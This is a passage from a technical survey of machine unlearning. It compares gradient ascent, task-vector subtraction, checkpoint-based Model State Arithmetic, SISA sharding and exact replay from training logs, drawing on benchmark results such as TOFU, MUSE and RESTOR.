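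Some unlearning rules instead shrink the differences between models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, start from a single trained model and vary the order of its deletion requests. If each update multiplies differences by 0.9, only 0.5% of an early difference remains after 50 further updates, and the final model depends mostly on the latest requests. The result then depends less on history, but two models can converge on a point far from the retrained model.

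### The directions that local unlearning can't reach

The part of d that ascent leaves unchanged supports a broader argument than the exponential growth does. In a linear model, every gradient on the forget set is a linear combination of the forget inputs, whatever the loss. A method that only adds such gradients can't move the parameters in directions outside the span of those inputs, so a better stopping rule won't remove this part of d.

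Suppose a model with two parameters starts at (0, 0). Stage A has one example, which requires the first parameter to equal 2. Stage B has one example, which requires the two parameters to sum to 2. Each stage moves the parameters the shortest distance that fits its data exactly, as happens when the penalty for moving is very weak. If the owner must remove all of A, retraining uses B alone and gives (1, 1).

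- B then A: training goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 1). A local method can change only the first parameter, and lowering it by 1 gives exactly the retrained model.
- A then B: training goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), where the sum is already 2, so stage B changes nothing. A local method can reach (1, 0) or (0, 0), but never (1, 1).

In the second case, training on A prevented an update that training on B would otherwise have made. This is path dependence, and no gradient on A contains the missing update. A local method could therefore succeed in principle when the forget set came last, but it generally can't when other training followed. This limit is less strict for neural networks, because their gradients can point in new directions as the parameters move.

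*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds a related effect in linear regression, where ascent does the most unnecessary damage to retained examples whose inputs align with those of the deleted examples.

### The same model with different retrained targets

Yu and colleagues compare different trained models that share one correct result. Their comparison doesn't rule out a cleverer local method, because an algorithm can give the same output for different inputs. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies the opposite case, where one trained model has several correct results.

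Radić and colleagues give the example of a learner that returns the leftmost positive point in its data. If one dataset has positive points at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 9, the trained model is 3 for both. After the point at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. An algorithm that receives only the model and the deleted point has the same input in both cases, so it can't get both right. It could satisfy the formal definition by always returning the same thing, so they also require it to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. With that condition, they show that no such algorithm can give a fixed, finite guarantee for every deletion from a hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier.

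The result depends on what the model stores, so a model that contained its whole training set would avoid the problem. For a threshold learner like the one above, trained on 1,000 examples from a million possible positions, the ordinary model holds about 10 bits of information about its data. It would need on the order of 1,000 bits to support deleting any set of up to 100 examples.

These are worst-case results, and a large language model may store a great deal about its training data. They also assume that the owner has kept nothing else. Yu and colleagues likewise exclude methods that use retained data, change training in preparation for deletion, or provide certificates under stronger assumptions. Their theorem covers only gradient ascent on a squared loss. Their evidence for other local methods and for language models is experimental.

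### Four positions for one training stage

For the main experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model was trained in four stages: instruction following, facts about the TOFU authors, mathematical reasoning and refusal training. The refusal data was the forget set, and its stage came first, second, third or last. The other three stages kept the same order, so retraining without the refusal data gives the same model for all four versions of a base model, apart from random variation between runs.

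They then unlearned the refusal training with ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. Each run made one pass over the forget set, or about 35 steps at the stated batch size. The table gives the scores for ascent. Each score is the fall in the average log-probability of the trained response and 20 rewordings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting.

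| Base model | Forget set first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The 13B and 14B models used half the learning rate of the others, which probably explains some of their lower scores. The negative score means the responses became more likely on average.

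Forgetting was slowest when the refusal training came last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their published scores contain two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. The effect also appeared with another learning rate schedule. It held at every learning rate tested for Qwen 1.5B, but only at the larger rates for the small Llama model.

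Confidence may be part of the explanation, because a model that has just finished refusal training is likely to be the more confident one. Suppose a model chooses between two responses, and gradient ascent lowers the log-odds of the trained one. The speed is proportional to one minus its probability, so a model at 88% starts moving six times as fast as a model at 98%. With small steps, the gap between them grows from about 1.9 in log-odds to about 44 before it levels off.

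This can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues found versions of both smaller Llama models that made nearly identical predictions at the start but still diverged during unlearning. They also trained with AdamW, which rescales small gradients and so should weaken the effect of confidence.

An owner with a log of updates can subtract the last stage of training exactly, and in the linear example it was the only stage that a local method could remove. Slow forgetting therefore doesn't mean that the last stage is the hardest to remove by other means.

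The order of training also affected skills that the owner wanted to keep. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the change in accuracy after ascent varied by 24 percentage points across the four versions of Llama 13B and by 28 points for Qwen 14B. Yu and colleagues describe these changes as losses, but their table labels higher values as better and gives only positive values for Llama 13B. It is therefore unclear whether accuracy rose or fell in each case, though the spread is the same either way.

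Yu and colleagues don't compare any of these models with the shared retrained model, because if the four disagree enough, they can't all match it. But different forget scores don't establish that disagreement, because each score measures a fall from that model's own starting point. A model that had its refusal training first may have lost some of it during the later stages, leaving less to forget. The pairs that began with nearly equal predictions and then diverged are better evidence of disagreement.

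### How far forgetting spreads

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also suppresses another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 prompts in three stages. Two stages taught different wordings of the same kind of answer, and the third taught a contrasting answer. They tried all six orders of the stages, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two wordings.

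In four of the six training orders, only the targeted wording became less likely, which they call superficial forgetting. In the other two, the two in which the model had learned the targeted wording first, both wordings became less likely than the contrasting answer, which they call deep forgetting. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only six orders.

Removing the targeted stage leaves two possible orders for the remaining stages, so the six models have two retrained targets, each shared by three models. In each group of three, one model forgot deeply and two forgot superficially. Different targets therefore can't explain the difference in forgetting.

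Yu and colleagues think superficial forgetting is often undesirable, but it may be the better result here if the goal is to match retraining. The other wording is in the retain set, so a retrained model would have learned it too.

### When ascent fails without training stages

Ascent can also fail to reproduce the retrained model when training has no separate stages. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Most settings of ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either barely changed the predictions or badly damaged the model.

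They attribute this to the similarity between forgotten and retained data. By their bound, a retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set of 1,000 examples has at most a 1.4% chance of differing from its test accuracy by 5 points or more. Ascent can easily push accuracy on the forget set far below that range. They also show that, in logistic regression, combining ascent and descent can produce a model further from the retrained model than the original was.

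*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single step of gradient ascent unlearns an example from a linear model or a small network. To rely on this result, a model's owner would need to know that the assumptions hold and how large a step to take.

### Subtracting a task vector

Besides GPT-2, Ilharco and colleagues edited CLIP, an image model that can classify pictures without training on the particular task. They subtracted task vectors (the weight changes from fine-tuning) and compared the results with gradient ascent. For the largest version, they averaged accuracy over eight target tasks and used ImageNet as the control.

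| Method | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |

The random vector shows that the edit's direction matters as well as its size. In the GPT-2 experiment, subtraction lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above 10 billion.

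These experiments don't test whether subtraction removes particular training data. Ilharco and colleagues didn't compare their results with a retrained model, and their method doesn't require the original model to have been trained on the fine-tuning data. They aimed to remove an ability, and the method did that well.

Subtracting a task vector is also much more stable than gradient ascent. In the linear setting above, fine-tuning on the forget set with small steps moves the parameters along the forget inputs towards an exact fit, and then stops. Subtracting α times that movement multiplies the difference between two histories by at most 1 + α. With α = 1, the difference at most doubles, however long the fine-tuning lasts, so not all local methods diverge exponentially.

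The scale of the subtraction still matters. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transfers task vectors from one image model to another. Subtraction at half scale lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and 1.7 points on ImageNet. At full scale, the drops were 35.2 and 6.7 points. At larger scales, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell together.

Results on language models are less consistent. MUSE is a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books, and one of its scores measures how closely a model reproduces the text it is meant to forget. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), subtracting a task vector raised the score for news from 57.9 to 77.4, while the retrained model scored 20.2. For books, subtraction lowered the score only from 99.7 to 99.3, while the retrained model scored 14.5. Rezaei and colleagues, using another model and their own settings, found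 that subtraction lowered the score for books from 49 to 13, just below the retrained model's 17. But a membership inference attack still detected that the model had trained on those books.

### Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint

Rezaei and colleagues call their method Model State Arithmetic (MSA). Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint θ₀ on the forget set gives θ₁, and fine-tuning it on a sample of the retain set gives θ₂. The unlearned model is

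θ_final − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

The last term is optional. In the TOFU tests, the retain sample was the same size as the forget set, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the full dataset. MSA requires only checkpoints, which developers often save anyway, and no log of updates.

The main test removed 20 of the 200 TOFU authors from OLMo-2-7B, a language model with public checkpoints. For each question about a removed author, GPT-4o judged whether the unlearned model's answer was closest to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several wrong answers. Each checkpoint is named for the number of tokens it had been pretrained on, out of about 4 trillion.

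| Model | Avoids the true answer | Matches the retrained answer | Remembers other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Retrained | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MSA, 500 billion | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| MSA, 2,207 billion | 76% | 40% | 85% |
| MSA, 3,691 billion | 83% | 44% | 85% |
| MSA, 3,859 billion | 82% | 45% | 83% |
| MSA, just before TOFU | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| Task vector | 53% | 26% | 82% |
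| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU, which alters the model's internal representations, was best at hiding the true answers and retaining information about the other authors. But the resulting model often refused to answer questions about removed authors, which a retrained model would not do. MSA's answers matched the retrained model's most often.

Checkpoints closer to the end of pretraining generally worked better. Using the earliest one erased information about the removed authors reasonably well, but it also erased much of the model's information about the other authors. The last three checkpoints gave similar results, even though the first of them came about 300 billion tokens before the end of pretraining.

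The 45% match rate is hard to judge against the 99%, because the 99% comes from comparing the retrained model with its own answers. That model was not trained on data about the removed authors, so its answers about them are made up, and a second retrained model might produce different ones. Rezaei and colleagues don't report how often two retrained models match, so 45% could be far from retraining or close to the best any method could achieve.

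They also chose α and β by scoring candidate values on 15% of the evaluation data, and the score partly measured how well the answers matched the retrained model's. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is probably fair. An owner without a retrained model couldn't choose the settings this way and might get worse results.

### Removing more authors

For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, Rezaei and colleagues removed three different shares of the TOFU authors. The MSA results in these experiments use the instruction-tuned model from just before TOFU training.

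| Authors removed | MSA matches retrained | Task vector matches retrained | MSA remembers others | Task vector remembers others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 35% | 40% | 97% | 94% |
| 10 (5%) | 43% | 33% | 88% | 79% |
| 20 (10%) | 44% | 25% | 85% | 46% |

The retrained model's recall was 98% in each case. Removing more authors increasingly damaged the model's recall of the rest, and the damage was much greater with task vectors than with MSA. MSA's match with the retrained model's answers didn't get worse as more authors were removed. Its lower score when two authors were removed comes from about 40 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, and MSA showed no clear advantage over task vectors at that size.

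One likely reason for the damage is that the authors share a format and much of their style. Fine-tuning on 20 authors therefore also teaches the model how to answer TOFU questions in general, and subtracting the resulting weight change removes some of that ability. The retain vector restores part of it.

### Recovering from false documents

RESTOR, another benchmark, trains a model on false documents about well-known people and other entities, which lowers its accuracy on 1,051 questions about them. Unlearning should restore the earlier accuracy. MSA used no retain data in this test.

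| Accuracy on RESTOR | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After the false documents | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Without the false documents | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| MSA, nearest checkpoint | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| MSA, furthest checkpoint | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| Task vector | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| NPO | 48.5% | 34.7% |

The false documents were the only data in the last stage, so the nearest checkpoint is itself the reference model. This makes it an easy test, because if MSA repeated the original fine-tuning exactly with α = 1, it would subtract the whole stage and return that checkpoint.

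The results from distant checkpoints are more informative. For OLMo, the checkpoint from 500 billion tokens recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, even though the model trained on another 3.5 trillion tokens before it saw the false documents. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that misinformation changes the weights in an unusually distinctive way, which may be why an early checkpoint worked better here than on TOFU.

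### Training after the forget set, and repeated exposure

Most unlearning benchmarks put the forget set at the end of training. Rezaei and colleagues cite the recency effect as evidence that this is the hardest case. This may be true for gradient ascent, but it should be the easiest case for MSA, because no later updates depend on the forget set.

They also tested a harder case by training Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. After the web text but before any unlearning, the model avoided the true answer to 48% of questions about the authors to be removed, compared with 5% when training ended with TOFU. With the instruction-tuned checkpoint from before TOFU, MSA raised this to 83%, the same as the retrained model, and its answers matched the retrained model's 45% of the time. With a checkpoint from just after TOFU, the figures were 73% and 37%.

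When the model trained on TOFU, then web text, then TOFU again, checkpoints from before the first exposure still worked best. They avoided the true answer to 75% or 76% of questions, compared with 67% for all three later checkpoints. For data that recurs throughout pretraining, the only checkpoint from before the first exposure may be a very early one, and very early checkpoints worked poorly on TOFU.

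Using an early checkpoint doesn't help every method. Rezaei and colleagues also ran NPO and other methods on earlier checkpoints and applied the resulting changes to the final model, which usually made the results worse. An early checkpoint hasn't learned the forget set, so these methods have little to undo. MSA instead trains the checkpoint on that data and measures what changes.

### How far the results conflict

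MSA's success is consistent with the impossibility result of Yu and colleagues, which covers only rules that use no retained data and ignore the model's training history. In the TOFU tests, MSA used retained data. In the RESTOR tests, it used gradients only on the forget set, but it computed them at a checkpoint chosen from the model's training history.

Rezaei and colleagues measure average behavior on benchmarks for a few training histories, which is a different standard of success from a guarantee that holds for every history. Good averages don't establish such a guarantee, but an approximation can still be useful in a particular case without one.

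In the two-parameter example, fine-tuning the checkpoint before A on A and subtracting the change from the final model gives the retrained model, (1, 1), only if A came last. In that case the checkpoint is already (1, 1), fine-tuning moves it to (2, 1), and subtracting the change gives (1, 1) again. If A came first, the checkpoint is (0, 0), and fine-tuning moves it to (2, 0). Subtracting any multiple of that change from the final model, (2, 0), leaves the second parameter at 0, because this checkpoint doesn't contain the update that B would have made without A.

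A retain vector can supply that update. Fine-tuning from (0, 0) on B gives (1, 1), and adding this change after subtracting A's update gives the retrained model. But B is the whole retain set in this example, so computing the retain vector is the same as retraining. When the vector is computed from only a sample of the retain set, as in the TOFU tests, the correction is partial.

Neither group tested MSA on the four training orders of Yu and colleagues. When the refusal training came last, the checkpoint before it would be the shared retrained model, so the owner could use that checkpoint. When the refusal training came first, the updates in the three later stages would have depended on it, and MSA would have to approximate their effect.

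## Replaying training from a saved checkpoint

A model owner with a checkpoint from before the forget set first appeared in training can recompute the later updates instead of approximating how they would have changed. The compute required depends mostly on when the forget set appeared, and one system controls this timing in advance.

### Separate models on separate data

Bourtoule and colleagues call their system SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The owner splits the training data into non-overlapping shards and trains a separate model on each, without exchanging gradients between them. To classify an input, the owner takes a majority vote of the models or averages their predicted probabilities. A deleted example has influenced only one model, so the others need no correction. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (cleverhans, 2020) calculates that with a million examples in ten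 shards, deleting one means retraining on 99,999 examples instead of 999,999.

The owner divides each shard into slices and trains the model on the first slice, then on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on, saving the parameters before adding each slice. To delete an example, the owner restores the parameters saved before adding its slice and repeats training from there without the example.

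Slicing saves a limited amount of training because the last stages use the most data. With many slices, deleting an example a fraction x of the way through the shard requires repeating 1 − x² of the training. The average over all positions is two thirds, so slicing makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average.

Scattered requests soon reach most of the shards. If K requests fall at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is

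1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, eight deletion requests affect 34% of the shards and 60 requests affect 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each, measuring speed by the number of examples to retrain on. Removing eight examples from Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and removing 18 from SVHN was 2.45 times faster. By the formula, sharding alone would make these removals about 3.0 and 1.7 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

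On ImageNet, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times faster. Top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points because each model had too few examples of each class to learn from. With ten shards, starting every model from a network pretrained on ImageNet reduced the loss of top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 4 points. But SISA can't then delete anything from the pretraining data, because that data influenced all ten models.

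SISA gives exact unlearning in the sense that its result is equivalent to retraining the same kind of ensemble on the retain set. Ordinary training on the retain set would instead produce a single model, which would be considerably more accurate on a task like ImageNet.

### A log for repeating one run

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X trains a single model in the ordinary way and logs every choice that affects training. The log has one entry per microbatch, a small group of examples that the GPU processes together. Several microbatches contribute gradients to each optimizer step.

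| Recorded for each microbatch | Bytes | Use in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the ordered example IDs | 8 | Checks that the same examples come in the same order |
| Random seed | 8 | Repeats the random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the same step size |
| Optimizer step number | 4 | Assigns the gradients to the right step |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the shape of the data |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the end of an optimizer step |
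| Checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged record |

A separate file holds the full list of example IDs. For a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the two files took 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. Amnesiac unlearning would have needed to store all 1,266 updates from the same run, about 7 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The log is small because it contains no gradients, so replay has to recompute all of them.

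To delete a set of examples, the owner finds the first optimizer step that used any of them and restores the latest checkpoint from before that step. The software then runs the recorded plan. Wherever the plan lists the ID of one of these examples, the software substitutes dummy text with zero weight in the loss. It never looks up the original text, so the owner can delete that text from the training data before replay begins.

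Setting an example's weight to zero removes its contribution and leaves the others unchanged only if the loss is a sum. With a mean over the remaining examples, deleting one of four would raise the weight of each of the others from a quarter to a third. Abdullah X therefore uses a sum from the start. If a deletion removes every example in an optimizer step, replay skips the step, because running AdamW with a zero gradient would still change the parameters through momentum and weight decay.

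For each test, Abdullah X ran a separate reference from the same checkpoint, with the original data still in storage but the forgotten examples at zero weight. The replay used storage from which the forgotten examples were missing. The two matched bit for bit, in every parameter and in the optimizer state, on three models:

- Pythia 160M, for four different patterns of deletion
- Pythia 2.8B, after the removal of a random 5% of the training examples
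- Llama 3.2 1B, after the removal of 400 of the 4,000 TOFU examples

Replaying each run with nothing deleted also reproduced the original model exactly, even though rounding errors easily drive two runs apart. The exact match required one GPU, fixed software versions, deterministic routines and a fresh random seed for every microbatch.

The reference and the replay share most of their code, so a mistake in that code would affect both, and they would still match. An independently written reference would be a stronger test. The match does show that the log is complete enough for these runs and that replay can work without the deleted text.

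### Three models without the same data

On Pythia 160M, Abdullah X also compared three ways of leaving out the same examples. Replay gives them zero weight. Filtering removes them from their microbatches, which makes the microbatches smaller. Repacking moves the retained examples together to fill the gaps, as would happen if someone deleted the rows and reran an ordinary training program. The table gives the Euclidean distance between each method's final parameters and the reference parameters.

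| Examples removed | Share of steps replayed | Zero weight | Filtering | Repacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in training | 100% | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 80% | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 41% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The distances for filtering are surprising because, in exact arithmetic, removing an example from a microbatch gives the same summed gradient as replacing it with a zero-weight dummy, unless the model makes random draws that depend on the batch's shape. Most of the distance therefore probably came from rounding differences that the changed shape caused and later steps enlarged, as in the repeated training runs. Removing 20 early examples led to about the same distance as removing 1,013 random ones.

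Repacking changes the rounding and also moves retained examples into different batches, so the model trains on them with different parameters and alongside different examples. When the deletions came late, repacking ended six times as far from the reference as filtering did.

A distance of 3.2 across 162 million parameters is only about 0.00025 per parameter, and the comparison doesn't test whether the models behave differently. But all three methods used the same retained examples and starting checkpoint. "Train without this data" describes all three resulting models, so it doesn't specify a single model unless the owner also states what happens to the empty places. Abdullah X doesn't claim that zero weights are the right choice in general. Repacking may be the better reference for matching a fresh training run.

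### How much of the run to repeat

Replay has to start before the first forgotten example. Suppose a run makes one pass over the data and m forgotten examples lie at random positions. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches with equal expected lengths. Replay can skip only the first stretch, which on average is 1/(m + 1) of the run, so it has to repeat about

m / (m + 1)

of the training. For one example that is 50%, for 20 examples 95%, and for 203 examples 99.5%.

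This assumes a checkpoint immediately before the first forgotten example, but real checkpoints are further apart. In the random deletion from Pythia 2.8B, the first forgotten example came at step 2 of 1,266, and the nearest earlier checkpoint was the start of the run. Replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

Training for multiple epochs further increases the share of the run that must be repeated, because every example appears in the first epoch and replay can skip only the part of that epoch before the first deleted example. In a run of e epochs, deleting m examples means repeating an average of 1 − 1/(e(m + 1)) of the run. With five epochs and one deleted example, that share is 90%.

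Replay saves much computation only when the forgotten data came late in training. Removing 203 late examples from Pythia 160M meant repeating 41% of the steps. An owner who can guess which data people will ask to delete could train on it last. When requests are unpredictable, SISA needs somewhat less retraining than replay. With 20 shards, even without slices, 20 random deletions require retraining on about 64% of the data, whereas a single model would need to repeat 95% of its run. But with SISA the owner has to run 20 models for every prediction and may lose accuracy.

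### What the exact match leaves open

Large models train on many GPUs, and Abdullah X has not shown exact replay in that setting. The order in which GPUs combine their gradients can change the rounding, and the way they divide the data can change the batches. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a training task that resumed with the same batch size but a different number of parallel workers. The data loader then gave the steps different data than it had originally. Recording example IDs, as Abdullah X does, would expose this particular fault.

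Logging also has to begin before training does, so replay can't remove data from an existing model that lacks a log and suitable checkpoints. All three test models had already been pretrained when logging began, so only examples from the later training could be deleted. Each test run covered only one deletion request. After a deletion, every old checkpoint saved after the first forgotten example still contains that example's influence, so the owner would have to replace those checkpoints with new ones from the replay before handling another request.

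The tests also do not show that replay changes what a model appears to know. Abdullah X scored how strongly each model preferred true answers to false ones on the questions behind the 400 deleted TOFU examples. The original and replayed models had almost the same distribution of scores, with a maximum gap of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both distributions were about 0.21 from that of a separately trained model that had never seen those examples.

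This could mean there was little to forget. Fine-tuning used a very low peak learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and Abdullah X has no scores from before fine-tuning to show how much the model learned about these authors. The separate model also came from a different training run, so the deleted examples may explain little of the 0.21 gap.

### Restoring the optimizer as well

A checkpoint for replay has to include the optimizer state because, as the momentum calculation showed, most of a batch's gradient may reach the parameters only in later steps. For SISA, Bourtoule and colleagues describe saving the parameters before each slice, which is enough only if the original run also starts a fresh optimizer at each slice.

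In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) tested what happens when an owner corrects only part of the state. Stewart trained small models on a stream of examples using an online version of L-BFGS, an optimizer whose memory is a short list of recent changes in the parameters and gradients. Stewart then deleted some of the examples and compared each corrected model with one trained without the deleted examples. The error combines the difference in parameters with the difference in how the memory would alter a gradient.

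| Correction | Recent deletions, error at once | Recent deletions, summed later error | Random deletions, error at once | Random deletions, summed later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 444,011 | 188 | 449,573 |
| Parameters only | 123 | 436,623 | 322 | 453,590 |
| Affected memory entries only | 316 | 448,272 | 188 | 449,573 |
| Replay of a short window | 0 | 0 | 205 | 434,590 |
| Replay of a window five times as long | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.9 |

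For recent deletions, correcting the parameters removed 63% of the immediate error but less than 2% of the later error. The optimizer still had the old memory, so its next updates differed from those of the comparison model. Dropping the affected memory entries left the parameters wrong. For random deletions, dropping entries changed almost nothing because the entries from the deleted examples had already left the memory. Those examples still influenced the parameters and the newer entries computed from those parameters.

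Replay corrects both parts together only if its window reaches back far enough. The short window was exact for recent deletions but failed for random ones. Summed over all of Stewart's experiments, the error with even the longer window was only 12% lower than with no correction. Correcting the parameters alone more than tripled the error. Stewart concludes that exact recovery needs a window that covers the relevant history.

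This small study used artificial, convex problems with 25 parameters by default, and developers rarely train large networks with L-BFGS. Partial corrections probably also fail for other optimizers with memory, but the errors may differ in size.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking training software, which found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models. In five of the problems, a resumed run differed from its checkpoint without any error message. At Amazon, one optimizer for the large language model GLM-5.3-Flash failed to restore its count of past steps. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%.

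A missing counter can matter this much because Adam uses it to set the size of its updates. Adam's running averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training. If the counter restarts at 1 after the averages have built up, Adam with the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 multiplies the average gradient by 10 and the average squared gradient by 1,000. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so the next update is about a third of its proper size.

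### When developers go back

Developers of large models often return to a checkpoint, usually to repair a fault. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a model with 375 billion parameters and saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The K2 Team returned to a checkpoint older than the latest one 40 times, going back by up to 4,217 steps. In 35 cases the reason was a spike in the loss.

In one case the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. After the team went back to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. The replays evidently didn't all follow the same path. This helped the team, which only needed one replay that avoided the spike, but an owner trying to reproduce a particular retrained model would need much stricter control over the run.

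The K2 Team also deleted most of its checkpoints over time, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps, or every 168 billion tokens at this model's batch size. An owner who received a deletion request after training would have to start from one of these checkpoints, and might have to repeat up to 168 billion tokens of training from before the deleted data appeared. The team also deliberately discarded the optimizer state halfway through the run, when it changed the data mixture, so an exact replay would have to discard it at the same step.

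The training of Marin 32B, a language model from an open project, comes closer to a real deletion. Near the end of training, the developers began a "cooldown", lowering the learning rate and switching to higher-quality data. They then found that a cached mathematics dataset was contaminated with material from the GSM8K benchmark and that their shuffling method was faulty. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), they cleaned the data and reran the cooldown, and the second cooldown produced the final model.

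The second cooldown removed the contaminated data, but it also used a new shuffling method and a cleaner mix of mathematics data, as Marin explains in a retrospective. Marin's model card reports much better results on GSM8K than after the first cooldown. Removing leaked benchmark material would normally lower that score, so the other changes probably had the larger effect. The developers wanted a better model and had no reason to keep everything else the same.

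Going back to a checkpoint doesn't help if the problem was there from the beginning. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes restarting the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from scratch after a trillion tokens. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) attributes the restart to a bug that gave the same random seed to GPUs that each needed a different one. The seeds affected how the model was initialized, so every checkpoint had the fault. Similarly, an owner who has to delete examples from the first batches would have to replay the whole run.
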